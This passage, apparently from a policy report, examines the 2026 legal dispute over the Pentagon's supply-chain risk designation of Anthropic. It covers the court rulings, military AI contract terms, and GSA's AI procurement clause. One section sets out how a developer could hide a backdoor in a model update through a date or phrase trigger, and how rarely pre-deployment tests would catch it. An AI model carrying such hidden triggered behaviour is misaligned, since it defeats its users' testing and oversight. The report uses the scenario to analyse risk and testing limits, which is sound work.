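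It is also unclear whether a "lawful" use must comply with such policies. Lee and colleagues understood the Pentagon to want no usage limits beyond those in statute. Defense One (2026) took "any lawful use" to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force. On either reading, a supplier that relied on Directive 3000.09 to keep a human in control could find that the contract did not require the Pentagon to follow the directive. The law of armed conflict would still apply, including its ban on deliberate attacks on civilians, but it does not specify how much of a decision a machine may make.

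Legal limits on surveillance of Americans are firmer. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs some kinds of intelligence collection, and the Pentagon cannot repeal either. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* noted that the June memorandum also forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". That adds little to an any-lawful-use clause, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law might permit. If the law already forbade everything Anthropic meant by mass surveillance, the Pentagon would have conceded only the principle by accepting the ban. Otherwise, Anthropic was right that obeying the law would leave a gap.

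Even a fixed statute needs interpretation, and Tillipman points out that the government is the first and often the only interpreter when it uses a model. Its lawyers may adopt a new reading in a classified opinion that the supplier never sees. Courts can correct them, but only if someone learns of the practice and has the right to sue.

A company's policy is not necessarily more stable than a Pentagon directive. Google and OpenAI both rewrote their military rules without asking anyone's permission, and a new chief executive could do the same at Anthropic. A signed contract is harder to change than either, because both sides have to agree, so the parties could have used one to keep the current rules in place even if the Pentagon later loosened its own. OpenAI says its agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", but Tillipman cautioned that nobody outside can judge how such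 a freeze would work without seeing the full text.

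## What the courts found about Anthropic's control over deployed models

Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A trial judge in California ruled for the company in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon a month later. The courts disagreed about Anthropic's power to decide how the next version of its model will behave. Neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to switch off a model the military already has.

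### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The best public evidence on Claude Gov is a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on it in her August 27 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no other role in deploying it. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model.

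A model's weights do not change after delivery. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records, so it has no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model themselves before using it.

The government did not contest this account, although it came from the company under suspicion. It offered no evidence of a technical route into a deployed model, and its own lawyers cited Ramasamy's declaration when describing the Pentagon's testing. The lawyers also did not claim that the Pentagon's audit of its existing Anthropic software had found any tampering.

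Anthropic has much more control before delivery than after, because it trains the model and thereby decides much of what the model will refuse. The company acknowledged this in both cases, and the Pentagon won in Washington on that basis.

### From remote shutdown to a poisoned update

Emil Michael's memorandum of March 2 contained the government's whole rationale for the designation that Lin reviewed. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this on a network it cannot enter, where the model is static and so does not drift.

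Much of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael thought the risk had been "potentially manageable" at first but grew as the company insisted on limits beyond what the law required, sought a say in operations, took the dispute to the press and questioned a use of Claude during fighting. Anthropic gave the appeals court news reports that linked that last episode to Palantir and the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

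The government maintained its claim about remote shutdown for about three weeks. In a court declaration of March 17, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained its technology, he submitted another declaration in which he discussed only the risk from new versions. In later filings, the government warned of a "poisoned" model and said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

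The revised theory is more plausible, because Anthropic does control what goes into a new version. But it fits poorly with Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused to sign. The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing on February 27 would not have made Claude any safer.

### The August ruling in California

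Lin decided the case on the undisputed facts, without a trial. She reviewed Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's post about contractors and the formal designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. She had suspended all three on March 26. Anthropic won most of its claims, but lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

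On the free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. In his post the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

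The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. It noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the trouble started only when it refused to drop its limits. This is a reasonable point, and the evidence for the two explanations is hard to separate because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a contractual refusal and a public criticism. Lin answered that the limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

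Courts give the government more freedom to act against a contractor's speech than against a private citizen's. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond the role of a dissatisfied customer. Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic at all, and the government conceded that no statute allowed that. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

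Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Because the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, it had to give Anthropic a warning and a chance to reply before acting, unless the matter was urgent. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the measures, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. Lin thought a chance to reply would have mattered because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it had remote access. She did not consider the risk from future models urgent, since the Pentagon decides when to install them.

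Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had argued that Anthropic met this definition because its contract limits gave it an "operational veto." Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon replace it. Lin wrote that a company does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or "stubbornly" insisting on its terms.

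The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent a hasty decision. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth did not discuss any such measures in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, which Lin took as a sign that officials had assembled the reasons afterward.

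The judge set aside the designation and barred agencies from carrying out the president's order. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement decisions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the appeals case, thought Lin had underestimated the military's difficulty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Lin's reasoning does not remove that uncertainty, but she said the Pentagon could deal with it as any buyer would, by choosing another supplier.

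### The September ruling in Washington

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 4713 of title 41 lets an agency bar a supplier from its information technology contracts and from subcontracts under them. Congress gave the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sole power to review such decisions, so Lin could not rule on this one. Anthropic filed its petition there, No. 26-1049, on the day it sued in California. The court consolidated it with a second petition, No. 26-1162, in June.

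On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", Bloomberg reported, and promised a quick decision. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

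The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

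Lin had found less significance in the same events. Her ruling described refusals only at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. On the overseas operation, she found no evidence of what had concerned the Anthropic executive.

Katsas based his decision on the word "manipulate". Under section 4713, a product is risky if "any person" might manipulate how it is designed or run and so deny users one of its functions. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas allowed that Anthropic might act "with noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, even if the developer tells the customer exactly what it did.

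Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." In other words, the Pentagon could avoid an unwanted change by keeping an old model, but that model would become less and less useful.

Katsas also accepted that Hegseth had considered whether milder measures would work. He wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. The lack of advance notice did not help Anthropic either. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. Katsas reasoned that an earlier hearing would not have changed the result, since the company had made its case and lost. He held that the need for speed justified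 the delay in hearing from Anthropic.

In March, Anthropic pointed out a weakness in the claim of urgency. The Pentagon had immediately barred contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. A military that expected sabotage at any moment would probably not have required that. But it might have if it feared only the next version and needed time to replace the current one.

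Katsas agreed that free speech law protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In his view, the Pentagon excluded the company because it had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be interpreted in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Read that way, it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

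The wording gives each side some support. In Katsas's favor, Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, and another, "extract data", describes something a supplier might do for profit without hostility. But every software company designs its product to do some things and not others. If that is manipulation, only the further requirement that an exclusion be necessary for national security separates risky suppliers from ordinary ones, and courts usually defer to the government on that.

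### The two definitions compared

The two statutes share most of their language.

| Element | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts named in both | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" | The same |
| Other acts | "otherwise subvert" | "extract data", "otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages of the product's life | From design to maintenance | From design to maintenance, plus "disposition, or retirement" |
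| Target | A national security system | Certain information technology products |
| Effects | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | In advance, or as soon as practicable if the need is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

If Anthropic openly trained its next model to decline some lawful military task, that would fall outside the definition in section 3252 but within the one in section 4713, as Katsas read it. Section 3252 would require the Pentagon to show that an American company with a top secret clearance was an adversary, and that training it had disclosed was a form of subversion. Under Katsas's reading of section 4713, Anthropic is a person, its training affects the model's design, and the refusal denies the user a function.

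Both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. Bot Mutiny reported that the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, because that reading did not govern the broader one. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and a defense contractor may use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon.

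The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because the difference in wording does not explain them. Both courts considered why Hegseth took the two actions against Anthropic in the same week. Lin found that he was punishing speech, while Katsas found that he was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They also disagreed about whether the need was urgent enough to act without warning. Both decisions remain in force because they concern separate government actions and neither court binds the other.

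### Could tests catch a hidden change?

Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a fault that Anthropic had planted. That lack of evidence was enough to decide the case, but it does not show that the tests would catch a fault that a developer was determined to hide.

They would easily catch a broad change. If Anthropic trained a new model to refuse all requests about targeting, it would fail as soon as testers tried prompts like those the military uses. A fault that appears only under rare conditions is harder to find. If a fraction p of prompts trigger the fault and the testers try n prompts, then

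chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 3,000 prompts has about a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one prompt in 1,000, but only a 3 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one in 100,000. If military staff sent 100,000 prompts a day, they would run into the rarer fault about once a day.

The testers would also have to recognize the fault. A refusal is obvious, but an intelligence summary that leaves out one of 12 relevant reports looks normal to anyone who has not read all 12. Comparing the new model with the old one helps only a little, because every new version gives different answers to many questions for harmless reasons.

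Sabotage would also be difficult because the fault has to appear in wartime to do any damage. If the trigger is common in military work, such as the name of a missile, realistic tests will probably include it. A trigger rare enough to escape the tests might never come up in a battle, and Anthropic could not send it because it has no connection to the network.

Anthropic could get around this by training the model to behave differently after a certain date, if the system gives the model the date. It could also use an odd phrase as the trigger and publish it in a document that an analyst might later give to Claude. Testers can look for a date trigger by giving the model false dates, but to find a phrase trigger they would have to guess the phrase. A hidden change is possible, so the Pentagon's general worry about opaque models is reasonable, but it had no sign that Anthropic had tried or planned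 to make one.

If the Pentagon distrusted a new version, it could decline to install it. Katsas was right that this protection weakens as the old model ages, but an aging model is a reason to find another supplier, which both sides agreed the Pentagon could do. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum.

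Better tests would not resolve Katsas's main concern, because his reading does not require secrecy. If tests revealed that a new version of Claude openly refused more military tasks, the Pentagon would still have to choose between that version and an outdated one.

### Whether the theory applies to every supplier

The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said that "trust" set Anthropic apart. Any developer that supplies new versions of a model could poison one, and Lin observed that many makers of ordinary defense software could do much the same with an update.

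Trust can be a legitimate reason to treat two suppliers differently. An army may buy a radio from a friendly country and refuse the same radio from a hostile one. A company that has publicly opposed certain lawful uses is also more likely to restrict those uses in its next model than a company that has accepted them. This supports the Pentagon's fear of open restrictions. It is much weaker support for the fear of secret sabotage, because a company planning to deceive its customer would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

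Katsas's reading is broader than the Pentagon needed, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In EdgeRunner AI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused far more military questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so by that measure OpenAI had manipulated its model more than Anthropic had. OpenAI also says it runs and updates the classifiers under its Pentagon agreement, which would give it more influence over a model in use than Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

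If the definition covers all of these companies, the secretary chooses which of them to exclude. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

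The statute requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and it lets the supplier challenge the decision in court. But Katsas accepted a complete break with Anthropic without requiring the Pentagon to examine how its contractors used Claude. Another supplier would have reason to doubt that these safeguards would protect it.

### The government's interest in Mythos

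Five weeks after the designation, the government was discussing a newer Anthropic model. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to defend computer systems against attack. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand. It later gave government partners access and did some of the security work for national security customers for free. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials for talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

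According to news reports in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose designation of Anthropic under the 2018 law was in force at the time.

Lin thought these dealings were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, and the government gave no evidence to explain them. One possible explanation is that searching software for flaws is safer than relying on a model in battle. Engineers can check each flaw that Mythos reports, and losing access would slow the work without endangering troops. Still, officials who believed Anthropic might poison a model to harm national security would be unlikely to let its newest model search critical software for weaknesses.

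When Lin ruled in late August, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. By then the Commerce Department had blocked access to Mythos 5 out of concern about what foreigners might do with it, and had then restored access.

### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier cases. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized Anthropic's broader warning that American companies could face punishment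 for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The argument about notice has some support from a ruling in August. In a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have let the company respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. The court would not presume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. Katsas could distinguish Anthropic's case because Anthropic had already made its arguments to the Pentagon and failed to persuade it. But officials may be harder to persuade after they have publicly called a decision "final", as Hegseth did on February 27.

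Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this petition for rehearing would probably succeed. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The court had not yet decided the petition when he wrote on November 20, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

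## Contract terms after the dispute

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and in the two months after it, three other developers agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. xAI accepted those terms for the use of Grok on classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic, and Google reached its own in late April.

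An any-lawful-use clause does not guarantee that the model will answer, and it does not establish who may change the filters.

### What the suppliers accepted

OpenAI has published more of its terms than the other suppliers. Its agreement limits the use of its models for weapons, automated decisions and surveillance. OpenAI calls these limits "red lines", but the contract language is narrower than the company's summary. The summary rules out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, while the contract does so only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and so adds no such requirement of its own.

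The wording also weakens OpenAI's assurance that the agreement preserves today's rules. The contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but only for testing autonomous systems. The phrase about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. OpenAI's filters and its refusal to put models on field devices may protect the weapons limit better than the contract does.

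Google's agreement is reportedly more permissive. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that it allows all lawful uses in classified settings and that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract includes some oversight language but gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Critics called the limits largely symbolic, and more than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive.

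Google probably gives up little with the sentence about a veto, since even Anthropic denied wanting a say in operations. The filter term matters more because a supplier that must loosen a filter on request may lose its only means of noticing that a customer has crossed a limit.

The eight agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1 are for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) described them as formal agreements, but the Pentagon's announcement contains no other terms of use. The companies include both cloud providers such as Oracle and suppliers of open-weight models, so one set of terms probably would not suit them all. OpenAI and Google are also among the eight, and it is unclear whether their May agreements replaced their earlier ones.

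In the table, "published" means that one of the parties released the term and "reported" means that journalists described it.

| Term | OpenAI | xAI | Google | Others in the May group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Published: all lawful purposes | Reported: all lawful uses | Reported: all lawful uses | Published: "lawful operational use" |
| Stated limits | Published: limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | Unknown | Reported: language on oversight, but no veto | Unknown |
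| Where the model runs | Published: classified cloud, not field devices | Reported: classified systems | Reported: classified settings | Published: secret and more sensitive networks |
| Who controls filters and refusals | Published: OpenAI | Unknown | Reported: Google, which adjusts filters at the government's request | Unknown |
| Developer's access | Published: cleared staff, who help run the system | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
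| Right to suspend or terminate | Published: termination after a breach. Suspension unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's entries on filters, access and termination come from its own description of the agreement, not from the contract language it quoted. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could cite its permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the filters. The quoted language does not establish which would prevail.

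The Pentagon let OpenAI keep this influence over a model in daily use the same week it called Anthropic a threat for supposedly having such influence. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether a supplier accepted the principle of lawful use than about who ran the filters.

### OpenAI's surveillance wording

The February contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but an agency that follows any procedure could say its monitoring is constrained. The word "private" left a second gap, because government agencies may legally buy personal information from data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that analyzing enough of this data with AI could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law.

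Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted within days that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement, Fortune (2026) reported. On March 2 OpenAI announced two additional sentences. The first states that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans within the United States. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

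The second sentence is a real gain because it commits the Pentagon to at least one limit beyond the law, which the Pentagon had refused to accept for Anthropic. Buying data from brokers is generally legal, but the Pentagon agreed not to use such data to track Americans deliberately. On its own, the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban goes only as far as existing law and so adds nothing to a lawful-use clause.

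The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow that prohibition. Suppose a military command buys a month of location records for two million phones in Houston and asks the model which ones visited a foreign consulate. The command breaks the agreement if it wants to know which Americans met the consul, but if it is looking for a foreign spy, it can say that it never intended to monitor Americans, even though it searches the same records and gets the same list. A classifier given only the prompt can't distinguish between these purposes.

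The wording also does not cover accidental collection. Anthropic had worried that a model might gather more information about Americans than its user wanted. That would not breach OpenAI's terms, because nobody intended it.

The Pentagon had a good reason to want a qualifier like this. Foreign messages often mention Americans, and a flat ban on processing information about them could stop an analyst from translating an intercepted email. A ban on "knowing" surveillance would have been a compromise. It would cover a command that knows its search will profile thousands of Americans, even if they are not the target, but not an analyst who comes across one American's name by chance.

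OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quoted does not include that affirmation. The affirmation also excludes particular agencies rather than intelligence work in general, which the contract expressly allows under certain laws and directives. In The Intercept's (2026) view, the company's muddled explanations that week had raised more doubts about how far it would go along with the government.

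OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the new contract language addressed the questions left by the old, but that the public should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

### What a developer can do about a breach

A developer can enforce any of these limits only if it learns of a breach. OpenAI might learn of one through its classifiers and cleared staff, but a developer that has neither on an air-gapped network would have to wait for a leak, a congressional inquiry or an admission by the customer.

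The developer would then need evidence of a breach. The prompts and logs belong to the government and are probably classified. A cleared employee who saw a forbidden search could not show it to an uncleared colleague or a reporter. The Pentagon could also dispute what the evidence meant, and under OpenAI's wording that dispute would be about what an official had intended.

Even a developer that proved a breach of contract might win little in court. The usual remedy is money to cover the loss, and a developer loses almost nothing when a paying customer runs a forbidden search. The people under surveillance suffer the harm, but they did not sign the contract and may never learn of it.

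A developer can still terminate the contract, but that does not stop a copy already on an air-gapped network. It would also consider what happened to Anthropic before terminating. OpenAI has a milder option: it can tighten a classifier to block one kind of request while keeping the rest of the service running. Google may have given up that option by agreeing to adjust its filters on request.

Better contract terms could help without giving a company any say in operations. The Pentagon could promise to report any breaches it finds. A cleared auditor from outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, could examine the logs each quarter and tell the developer only whether anyone had crossed a limit. The parties could also agree that a confirmed breach suspends one type of use until they resolve it. OpenAI's published terms include none of these provisions.

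### The civilian clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, drafted a standard clause setting out its terms in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated March 6. The draft went further than permitting any lawful use. It would give the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms from the supplier.

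Together, these terms would have made a developer's usage policy almost unenforceable. The clause would have overridden the policy, and the developer could not have revoked an agency's license for breaking the policy. The developer might not even have detected a violation, because the draft barred a supplier's staff from reading government prompts except where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident.

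The draft also required a supplier to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a new version of a model alongside the old one before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. A civilian agency could then have tested a replacement before losing a model it trusted. The supplier had to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes to the AI systems it used, and to report within seven days any change that materially weakened a model's safeguards or performance.

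Industry objected to the draft's breadth, its unlimited license, its ban on foreign components and GSA's informal way of making the rule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The license was a particular problem for resellers, because a company selling an agency a chatbot built on another firm's model would have had to grant rights that the developer might never have given it. The reseller would also have been responsible for the developer's compliance, even though the developer had signed no contract with the government and might not know that an agency was using its model.

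GSA published a revised draft on June 17.

| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft |
|---|---|---|
| License | Irrevocable, for any lawful government purpose | Irrevocable, but only for the work defined in the contract |
| Refusals | None based on supplier policy | Removed |
| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause prevails | Kept |
| Notice of changes | 30 days ahead for planned material changes, and within seven days if safeguards or performance get worse | Kept |
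| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must maximize the use of US-controlled models |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Suppliers must ensure it |
| Ownership of custom work | Government | Kept |
| Changing terms in a single order | By agreement on some subjects, including the license | Only with the contracting officer's written authorization |

The new license covered only a model's commercially available features, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out. An agency that bought a model to summarize benefit claims could not have switched it to screening travelers under the same order. The revision also freed suppliers from disclosing model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

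The 30-day notice rule would have slowed suppliers down. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to GSA customers on July 10. Under the rule, it would have had to notify them by June 10 to do so.

PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but wanted GSA to narrow its claims to data and intellectual property and allow time to phase in the terms. Will (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had serious objections, including to the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

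GSA issued a final version in late September, effective October 19. As Will reported, it is a "class deviation", a policy that stands until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from November 6, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

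The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms. It replaces the strict neutrality rule with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to have models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Will does not list a return of the any-lawful license or the ban on refusals among the changes since June. But the government gained a broader right to stop using a model. In June it could suspend use until the supplier fixed a performance problem, and now it may suspend use "at any time".

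Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### Whether a supplier can meet a no-refusal term

GSA dropped its ban on model refusals, but other buyers may still want one, since Hegseth's January strategy called for models free of usage policy constraints. Whether a supplier can comply depends on what causes the refusal.

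A supplier can easily loosen a filter by raising the threshold at which it blocks an answer, or switch it off for one customer, so Google can keep its reported promise to adjust its filters.

GSA's March draft stated that the ban did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. This exempted trained refusals, which are part of the weights. In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), Gibson Dunn therefore expected the ban to affect mainly filters and other safeguards that operate while a model is in use.

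With that exception, the ban might have achieved little. In EdgeRunner AI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 46.3 percent of the military questions unanswered, and switching off its outside filter could have reduced that to 33.5 percent at best. The remaining refusals came from the model itself, and the exception would have allowed them.

The exception also encouraged a worse design. A developer that wanted to keep its limits could have moved them from filters into training, which the ban did not cover. Filters are easier to adjust for a particular agency, so the government would have ended up with cruder limits that took longer to correct.

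Without the exception, a supplier would have to train a separate model for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. This is feasible for a large customer, and training to reduce refusals can make them much rarer. EdgeRunner's results showed that general training on a customer's documents is not enough.

No supplier could honestly promise that a model will never refuse. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to avoid a subject, because it misclassified a harmless request as dangerous, or because it lacks the information to answer. Only the first kind of refusal clearly enforces a supplier's policy, but all three can have the same wording, and the model's explanation may be wrong. To prove a breach, a contracting officer would have to find out how the developer trained the model, but the June draft let suppliers keep their trade secrets.

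A contract could instead set a maximum refusal rate on an agreed set of lawful requests. This is something both sides can measure, within limits. If a model refuses none of *n* requests chosen at random from an agency's normal work, then with 95 percent confidence

true refusal rate < about 3 ÷ *n*

If the model refuses none of 300 test requests, it probably refuses fewer than 1 percent of such requests. To show that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 test requests with no refusals.

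The agency would also have to score the answers, because a supplier could meet the target with a model that rarely refuses but often gets the law wrong, like the small Qwen model in the WARBENCH tests.

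## Open-weight models as a way around vendor control

A government can avoid most of this bargaining by choosing an open-weight model, which it can copy and change within the terms of its license. Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection AI, a New York startup that supplies such models to government agencies, said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

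### What the weights give a government

A developer cannot remotely shut off a closed model running on an air-gapped network, such as OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. With an open-weight model, a government can also make as many copies as it needs. A navy could install one on 50 ships and move it to new servers when the old ones fail, without renewing a license key or depending on sealed hardware.

Nobody can force the navy to update a downloaded model either. OpenAI withdraws older models from its service for federal agencies, but a downloaded model remains available as long as someone keeps the files. The navy can also tune the model on its own records without asking the developer.

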